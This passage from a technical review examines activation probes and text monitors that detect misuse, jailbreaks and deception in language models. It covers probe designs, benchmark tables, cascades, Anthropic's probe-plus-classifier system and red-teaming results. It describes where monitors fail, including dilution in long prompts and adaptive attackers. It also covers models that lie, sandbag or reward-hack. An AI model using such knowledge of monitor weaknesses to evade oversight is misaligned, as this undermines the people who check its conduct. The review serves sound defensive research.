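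The weights help, but they have to add up to 1. If q_h·y_j is 5 for the 20 harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. The harmful passage then gets 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

The work per token doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer, because for each head the software needs to keep only the current weighted average A and the sum of the weights so far. When a new token has value v and its weight is a fraction β of the updated sum, the new average is A + β(v − A).

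MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduce, avoids dilution by taking only the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless text can't lower this maximum, but it can raise it by chance. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

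The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It takes the attention-weighted average over each run of 10 consecutive tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. For a window that ends at token t, one head computes

v̄_t = Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j, with j running from t − 9 to t

where v_j is the token's value and α_j its attention weight, and the head's output is the maximum of v̄_t over all t. A harmful passage of 20 tokens fills at least one window completely, however long the prompt is. A single stray token usually has less effect, because the window averages it with its neighbours. Kramár and colleagues chose this design, with 10 heads, as their "selected probe".

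### Results of the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested each classifier on nine kinds of prompt. To choose thresholds and compare classifiers, they combined the error rates into a weighted average,

weighted error = Σ w_i·error_i / Σ w_i

with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives". Hard negatives are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. The low weight means that the researchers would accept some false alarms on these.

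The table shows the main results. The Gemini models in it are text monitors, which received the prompt with an instruction to classify it. "Known jailbreaks" are attack prompts altered with publicly available methods.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red-teaming missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
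|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 8.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 33.87% | 10.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 3.33% |
| Rolling-window training, MultiMax in use | 2.50% | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 0.5% | 22.01% | 22.97% | 3.58% |
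| AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 0.1% | 32.05% | 27.61% | 11.28% |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.41% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 2.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 0.7% | 27.41% | 41.76% | 10.64% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% | 30.50% | 44.78% | 5.17% |
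| Mean linear | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 70.48% |

The column for long attacks shows the dilution. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of them and the ordinary attention probe 87.88%, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. MultiMax missed only 0.4%, but it also flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts, as one would expect from a maximum over so many tokens. The mean probe still had a weighted error of only 6.18%, because ordinary traffic has so much weight in that measure.

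Training on long prompts also solves the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train. A defender can avoid most of this expense with the right design.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two of them, which both pick out extreme values across tokens, much as MultiMax does. The later one had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's 2.64%.

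A probe's results depend partly on the random seed used to train it. The researchers therefore trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. When they resampled these runs, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time, but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. Design matters a great deal, but the results are too close to rank the best designs.

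### Did the probes beat the language models?

The paper's text and table conflict on how the best probes compare with language models. According to the text, the probe trained with a rolling window and run with MultiMax outperforms every language model. In the table, its weighted error is 2.50%, worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. Of the three language models, only the smallest, Flash Lite, did worse than the best probes. The table is more reliable, and it supports the more modest statement elsewhere in the paper that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

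The order also depends on how much a missed attack counts. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which put the selected probe's error at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. They raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. At a weight of 1, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the automated red-teaming prompts. A provider can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the weights it chooses, while these text monitors gave only yes-or-no answers. That flexibility is useful, but it also lets a provider make a probe look better by deciding that missed attacks matter less.

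The two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. The selected probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks and long attacks, and it flagged fewer hard negatives (6.71% of the short ones, compared with 14.09% for Flash). Flash did better on attacks that develop over several turns. The probe missed 26.25% of these, but its training data contained only 41 examples of them, so more data might narrow the gap.

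The largest gap is in automated red-teaming, where the selected probe missed 42.46% of prompts and Flash missed 20.65%. For this test, a language model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them. The researchers kept a rewritten prompt only if the reply to it was at least as harmful as the reply that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. Without this filter, the test could count a monitor as wrong for letting through a request that the rewrite had accidentally made harmless. The final prompts came from a single pass, so none was tailored to a particular probe's weaknesses, although the paper calls the test "adaptive".

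Kramár and colleagues tested only probes that use one layer and classify the user's input. They did not compare these with probes that use every layer, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does, or with monitors that also check the model's reply.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also tested the cascade described earlier, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a Gemini model classifies those where the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

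To choose the two thresholds, imagine starting with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. The provider can save calls by letting the probe pass the prompts with the lowest scores. If it does this for the lowest k prompts, the total loss changes by

L(k) = Σ (loss if the probe passes the prompt − loss if the language model decides)

summed over those k prompts. Letting the probe flag the m highest-scoring prompts changes the loss by a similar sum, R(m). The two changes don't affect each other, so the total is L(k) + R(m). The algorithm can therefore compare the two ends of the range and keep taking the saving that adds the least error per call. Some savings even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. This is how a cascade can do better than either of its parts.

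The cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It consulted Flash on less than 10% of prompts, though the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in cost, because the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also chose the best setting using the test results, which makes it look a little better than it is.

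McKenzie and colleagues got similar results with their own cascade. Combining a probe with a weak text monitor usually worked better than using either one alone, even when the text monitor was worse than the probe. Adding a probe to their strongest text monitor did not improve its best score, but gave comparable results with less computation.

### Spending more computation inside the probe

A cascade of this kind requires a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, instead built a probe that can do more work on hard cases by itself. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds terms that capture how entries of the activation vector act in combination. If z is the average activation over the prompt, the score with terms up to degree n is

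P(z) = w₀ + z·w₁ + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r} (z·u_{k,r})^k, with k running from 2 to n

The first two terms are the linear probe. The degree-2 term depends on products of pairs of entries, the degree-3 term on products of three, and so on. Learning a separate weight for every pair and triple would require an enormous number of weights, so each degree uses only 64 learned directions u_{k,r}, each with a weight λ_{k,r}.

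Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe, freeze it, fit the degree-2 term to correct the probe's errors, freeze that, and continue to degree 5. Each shorter version therefore also works as a classifier. In use, the software adds one term at a time, converts the running score into a probability after each, and stops if the result is close enough to 0 or 1.

Suppose the software stops whenever the probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 0.95, so the software flags it at once. A prompt with a linear score of 0.5 has a probability of 0.62, so the software continues. If the degree-2 term lowers the score by 1.2, to −0.7, the probability is 0.33 and the software continues again. If the degree-3 term lowers the score by another 2, the probability falls to 0.06 and the software lets the prompt through. Because most prompts are clear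 cases, the average amount of computation is only slightly above that of a linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. On the test set, the polynomial probe's F1 was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's, depending on the model. For Gemma 3 27B, the polynomial probe scored 88.86 and the linear probe 88.03. The gain was larger for some categories of harm, and accuracy on requests for individuals' private information rose by almost 10 points.

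Changing the data affected the results far more than adding terms to the probe did. On held-out prompts from the training collection, the same linear probe on Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 97.83, almost 10 points higher than on the test set. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, a polynomial trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 7.99% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.53% for the linear probe. On a collection from OpenAI, both wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts. Oldfield and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in what counts as harmful, and give examples of crude jokes that are labelled harmless in one collection but would count as harmful in the other. Where that is the cause, more computation can't help, because the provider first has to decide what the monitor should catch.

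The polynomial also takes the average activation of the whole prompt as input. Its extra terms would probably do little to help detect a short harmful passage in a very long prompt, because averaging dilutes the signal before any term is computed.

### Reusing a probe on a new model

Providers replace their models often, and a monitor takes more work to maintain if each release requires a new probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether an old probe still works on a new model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means further training on text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

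The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were missing from its training data.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successor. Yet the probes' AUROC, 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, mostly from the OR-Bench benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

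Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form equally wide, round clouds and the safety direction rotates by an angle θ, an unchanged probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so losing 13% of the separation would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. Probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than predicted, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction and did not affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a large angle alone does not show that a probe has stopped working.

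Even if a probe's AUROC is stable, a provider would need to measure its recall at a low false-positive rate before reusing it. Tsatsos did not report this recall, and in Llorente-Saguer's tests on Gemma 3, described earlier, it fell sharply when a probe moved from a base model to its chat version.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can work poorly on another, even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench because they received lower scores overall. A similar shift may partly explain the collapse in accuracy in *False Sense of Security*. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so a general shift in scores can greatly reduce it even if the probe still ranks the prompts well.

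Harmless prompts that sound dangerous caused the most false alarms. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in OR-Bench, but at most 3% of everyday instructions. When Tsatsos applied the probes to the distilled models, the false-alarm rate on the dangerous-sounding prompts rose to between 38% and 68%. Such a monitor would wrongly flag prompts from a security researcher or a nurse far more often than prompts from the average user.

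These errors suggest that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. Tsatsos checked this by comparing the probes with a classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the prompt. On XSTest, where both classes contain the same alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On OR-Bench, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher. The probes detect something beyond vocabulary, but how much depends on the test, so a provider should compare any probe with a simple text classifier on data from its own service.

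### Attackers who adapt

In all these tests, the researchers chose the prompts without looking for the particular probe's weaknesses. An attacker can look for them by changing a prompt after each failure until the probe misses it. Held-out recall is an average over the test prompts, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to find a prompt the probe misses.

A persistent attacker may get past a probe even if its miss rate is low. The selected probe in the Gemini study missed 3.03% of long attacks. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent. Similar prompts tend to get similar scores, which makes blind repetition less effective, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than chance. The provider also gets about 49 warnings and can close the account. Testing on a fixed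 dataset doesn't show how the attacker learns or how the provider responds.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. McKenzie and colleagues warn against relying on a single probe for critical decisions, but note that targeted attacks on probes often require white-box access, which users of a hosted model do not have.

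A false-positive rate measured on held-out data should hold up reasonably well in use if the test traffic resembles the service's real traffic, because ordinary users have no reason to search for prompts that set off a monitor. Kramár and colleagues measured theirs on 33,132 ordinary short prompts, which is enough to estimate a rate of 0.7% quite precisely. A provider can use such figures to decide whether a probe's false alarms are rare enough to make it practical, but it needs attack tests to find out how much protection the probe gives.

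## Comparisons of activation monitors with text monitors

Held-out tests show how often a probe is right, but not why it can match a language model that reads the same conversation. Activations might contain evidence about a model's behaviour that a text monitor can't find in the conversation, which would give the defender an information advantage. Or the probe might use the same evidence with less computation, because the monitored model has already done most of it. That would be a cost advantage, which a provider could match without probes by spending more.

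Strictly speaking, activations can't add any information to the text a model has processed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a short proof. Let O be all of that text and f the function that the model's weights compute. The activations are A = f(O), so any rule h that a monitor applies to them is also a rule about the text, h(f(O)). Formally, I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that someone who knows the text can learn nothing more about the behaviour Y from the activations.

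The proof assumes a text monitor with unlimited computation and access to all the text. A real one usually has neither the monitored model's weights nor the capacity to simulate the model, and it may not have access to all of the model's input, such as the developer's instructions. Providers therefore need to know how much a realistic text monitor misses.

### Does the original run matter?

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced a behaviour, or does as well when the same model rereads a similar transcript. In the sycophancy task, a model judged whether the writer of an anecdote from an online forum was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. In the prompt-injection task, a model reviewed a proposed code change, and the tool that fetched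 the change also returned a planted instruction to accept it. In both tasks, the models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning.

The researchers ran each case with and without the hint or injection. If q* is the suggested answer, q the model's answer with the suggestion and q_c its answer without it, the behavioural label is

y = 1 if q = q* and q_c ≠ q*, and otherwise 0

The researchers dropped every case in which the model didn't give the suggested answer. All the remaining transcripts therefore end with that answer, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have given it without the suggestion.

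The monitor is a small set of extra weights that is turned on only after the conversation ends. It answers a follow-up question, such as whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, by reading what the model stored at every layer while processing the conversation. To check whether such a monitor can use information that exists only in the activations, the researchers added a random vector to the activations with either a positive or negative sign. The monitors learned to identify the sign, although the text did not reveal it.

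For the main test, the researchers trained one monitor on the original computations and three on altered versions of the transcripts, which the same model processed afresh:

- **Paraphrased:** another model reworded the anecdote or the reviewing instructions. In the code task, the tool's response also changed format.
- **Serialized:** the words stayed the same, but the whole conversation became a single user message.
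- **System-prompted:** the words and the chat format stayed the same, but a new system prompt told the model that it was seeing a replay.

All four monitors had to predict the label from the original run. The table gives their average AUROC over five training runs, each with a new split of the data.

| Task and model | Paraphrased | Serialized | System-prompted | Original | Gain over best control |
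|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.010 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.009 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| Prompt injection, Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.009 |

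The original computations helped in every row, but by at most 0.014, which means the monitor ranks about 14 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. For Gemma 4 12B on sycophancy, the confidence interval includes zero. The injection task has only two models because the larger ones almost always accepted the code or almost always rejected it.

Training mattered much more than access to the original run. When the researchers asked the untrained models the follow-up question, the AUROC on sycophancy was only 0.64 to 0.80, even though these models had access to the whole original run. The exact wording also mattered more, since the paraphrased control scored 0.07 to 0.10 lower than the original on that task.

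In these controls, the monitored model rereads the transcript and the monitor still uses that model's activations, so they are not text monitors in the usual sense and the experiment doesn't measure how well an unrelated language model would do. It does suggest that a provider could save conversations as text, run them through the same model later and lose little accuracy, although it would have to pay for a second pass.

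### Why rewording exposes a larger gain

Paraphrasing the anecdote changed the label in 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases. With the hint, the model gave the suggested answer under both wordings, so its answer without the hint must have differed. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one trained on original computations did best for every model, often by a wider margin than on the full test set.

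A likely reason is that the model was close to evenly split between verdicts in these cases. If a model strongly favours the verdict that the author was in the wrong, it will give that verdict however the anecdote is worded, and a monitor can infer this from any run that preserves the meaning. If the model is almost evenly split, small details of how it processes the exact text can tip its answer. The original run preserves these details, but a new format or system prompt changes them. This explanation is a hypothesis, as Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

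The monitors seem to use more than the model's confidence. A baseline that used only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers scored 0.92 to 0.96 on sycophancy overall. But its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on the cases where rewording changed the label than on the others.

### Tests against text-only baselines

Several other direct comparisons of activations with text found no gain from using activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that translate activations into words. The tasks asked for facts related to the input, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool and the baseline both averaged 0.64 accuracy. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68 and the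 tool 0.61. The researchers also reconstructed enough of the input from the activations to match the better tool on most tasks, so a good score may only show that the tool recovered the text.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to sycophancy detection. An agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The researchers ran every edit, so they knew the right answers. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

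The agent could then consult one of three tools that describe activations in words. Across 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed the agent's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 compared with reading the transcript alone, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never described one as causing the other.

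In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a linear probe found information about a hint in the activations, but none of three tools turned it into text that a monitor could use. This null result reflects the limits of the tools more than those of the activations. A trained probe doesn't need the activations to be translated into text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that asking the model is a reasonable baseline when computation is plentiful, but that probes can do substantially better with enough training data.

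When probes beat text monitors, the size of the gain depends on how good the text baseline is. Gao found that adding activations to a text classifier raised recall from 37.8% to 64.2% on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes benchmark, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. But that classifier used only word statistics, and McKenzie and colleagues' best language-model monitor had higher recall than their probe.

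Gao's test on refusals is more convincing, because the text baseline also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Adding activations raised recall from 61.3% to 71.9% in predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. But for agents facing prompt injections, the text baseline caught two of 38 harmful cases and the combined monitor caught only one. For web agents, the AUROC gain of about 0.02 was within the margin of error.

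A fair comparison also gives both monitors access to everything up to the same point. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned about its decision, but substantially afterwards. The classifier read only the prompt, so the later gain could come from the reasoning text, which a text monitor could also read.

A model's own activations do seem to contain extra information about which facts it remembers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. The two kinds of probe did about equally well over full test sets, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. Among questions where the models differed, probes of the model's own activations had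 an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. This makes sense if the signal reflects which facts a model has learned, since the question doesn't reveal that.

### How much white-box access helps detect lies

Lying is a good test for activation monitors because a false reply can look like an honest one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well an auditor could detect lies with different levels of access. They used about 5,000 transcripts from each of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

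The auditor trained a small neural network on the text alone, then added the reply's log-probabilities, and then added activations from the language model's hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. With text alone, the best AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each later layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98.

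These figures probably overstate how much more information a provider would get from activations than from text. The text input was a compressed count of the words in the query and reply, which is much weaker than having a language model read them. The auditor also couldn't see the system prompt with the instruction to lie, but the activations could contain traces of it. A provider would normally have that prompt and could give it to a text monitor. The gain is more relevant to an outside auditor who can't see all the instructions.

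The signal was also specific to the kind of lie. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kinds of lie the network had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds, and more training data sometimes made the transfer worse. Performance fell almost to chance on one kind, in which a model facing a harmful request gives a different answer from its usual one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that *Liars' Bench*, the source of these transcripts, had also found that detectors often failed to generalise between kinds of lie, particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

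A probe can also detect one model's deception from the activations of another model that reads its transcripts, which suggests that some of the evidence is in the text. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash as it read transcripts of Gemini agents at work. The probe detected falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979 without access to Gemini's activations. However, its recall was only 18.9% at a 1% false-positive rate, so a monitor set to that rate would miss most falsified work.

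### The 2024 claim about resistance to attack

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that probes were competitive with strong text classifiers on ordinary tests and more robust to adversarial pressure "across all levels of access". It also found that the two kinds of monitor make different errors. If the robustness result held generally, defenders would have a reason to prefer probes even if text monitors cost nothing to run.

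Later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Probes worked better than methods that relied on prompts and transcripts, and correctly flagged one model that was hiding its abilities. But they also flagged harmless models that had been trained to have unusual habits. In the phase when it could use probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly.

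The game had too few models to estimate error rates, and the first team could train the models, which gave it far more control than an ordinary user has. Still, the game shows that a probe can be more robust than the text methods used alongside it and yet be easy to mislead.

### Mostly a cost advantage, with exceptions

For misuse by users, the main benefit to defenders of reading activations appears to be lower cost. The harmful request is usually in the conversation, which gives a capable text monitor enough evidence to detect misuse, and the best text monitors match or beat probes in many of the tests. Probes are still valuable because their lower cost lets a provider check every conversation.

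The answer could change for conduct that a model never puts into words, such as hiding an ability or pursuing an objective it doesn't mention. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* studies one such case, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored and the final output shows little sign of it. Models that researchers have trained to have hidden behaviours are another example. Karvonen and colleagues point out that tools for reading activations helped with such models in earlier studies, because the hidden behaviour showed up as content absent from the prompt.

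The sycophancy experiment is a mild example, since the models produced no reasoning and no statement of whether the hint had influenced them. The experiment does not show whether an unrelated text monitor could have found the same evidence.

Unspoken conduct is also the hardest kind to train a probe on, because nobody can label it by reading transcripts. Oldfield and colleagues got their labels by running each case twice, which works for a hint that researchers can remove but not for an objective nobody knows about. Developers can train models to misbehave and use them as examples, but the lie-detection results suggest that a probe trained on such examples may miss misconduct that arises in other ways.

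## Tests in which people or programs attacked the monitored system

Researchers can't use a fixed set of prompts to test how well a monitor withstands attackers who adapt, so they also have people or programs attack the monitored system, which is called red-teaming. The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows, so a success rate is hard to interpret without that information.

### Four kinds of attack test

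Published tests of probes follow four designs.

| Design | What the attacker can learn about the monitor | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Nothing, because the prompts existed before the test | Protection against known attacks |
| Replayed attacks | Nothing, although the attacker adapted to the model's replies | How many past successes the monitor would have caught |
| Live attacks through the text interface | Whether the system blocks each attempt | Protection against a hosted model's users |
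| White-box attacks | The weights, the activations and the probe's scores | Protection if nothing about the system is secret |

The table lists attackers from weakest to strongest. A monitor that misses fixed attacks will miss them in the other settings too, because a stronger attacker can send the same prompts. Even if it catches the fixed attacks, it may still fail against an attacker with more information.

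Results vary widely even among fixed attacks. The automated red-teaming in the Gemini study, where the selected probe missed 42.46% of prompts, used fixed attacks. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary probe on four families of fixed attacks against Qwen2.5 7B. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe missed 33% of the successful attacks in one family and 86% in another. An average over fixed attacks therefore depends on which families the researchers include.

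### The system that Anthropic built

The largest live test covers Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had no probe. One text monitor read the user's prompt and another read the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model.

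In one report, an apparent universal jailbreak was the result of a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had flagged a reply. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version was more practical, but it still raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved this design in three steps. Further testing had uncovered attacks that succeeded because neither monitor judged the prompt and the reply together. The researchers therefore first built an exchange classifier, a text monitor that reads the reply in the context of the prompt. It was more robust than the pair of monitors it replaced but needed 50% more computation. They then put a smaller text monitor in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges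 reached the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller monitor with a linear probe.

### Training a probe to judge a reply as it appears

The probe has to stop a harmful reply before the model finishes it, but each of its training labels applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If the probe learned to classify every token in it as harmful, it would also learn to flag such paragraphs in harmless exchanges.

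Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by changing how they compute the training loss. At each token t, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector ψ_t and computes a raw score:

z_t = w·ψ_t + b

They average this score over the latest M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ_k z_{t−k}, with k running from 0 to M − 1

Suppose one token scores 10 by accident and the 15 before it score −2 each. The average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, so the accident does not raise an alarm. If 16 tokens in a row score 2 each, the average is 2. Because the window is short, earlier harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage as it can when a probe averages over the whole prompt. When deployed, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number between tokens.

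The second change is to weight the loss. If y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores.

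If a harmful exchange has three positions that score −4, −4 and 3, the unweighted average of the penalties is about 2.7, and training would push up the two low scores even if the text there was harmless. With the weights, the third position counts for 99.8% of the total and the loss is only about 0.06, so training puts little pressure on the two low scores. If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be about 3.0, compared with 1.0 for the plain average. The weighting therefore allows low scores at the harmless start of a harmful exchange but increases the penalty for a single confident false alarm, which in use would cut off a legitimate reply.

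Both changes helped when the researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. A probe using activations from all layers missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. It did better than the smaller text monitor and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

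### Combining the probe with a text monitor

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a text monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_text

A probe score of 2 and a text score of −4 combine to −0.7, so strong evidence from the text monitor that an exchange is harmless can outweigh weak evidence from the probe that it is an attack. Keeping the probe in the final decision still helps, because the two make different mistakes. On the replayed exchanges, the probe and the text monitor ranked exchanges less alike than two text monitors did, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone. The researchers chose the best weights for this comparison on the test data, which slightly overstates the combination's advantage, but equal weights did almost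 as well.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text monitor, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of what the model itself needs.

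### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

In the live tests, participants sent prompts to the protected model and tried to find one strategy that worked on eight weapons questions. The researchers gave them practice questions in the later campaigns and offered up to $35,000. A language model graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half as many points as an undefended model's answer. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produces harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

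| System | Computation for monitoring, relative to the first | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply monitors | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text monitors in a cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text monitor | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

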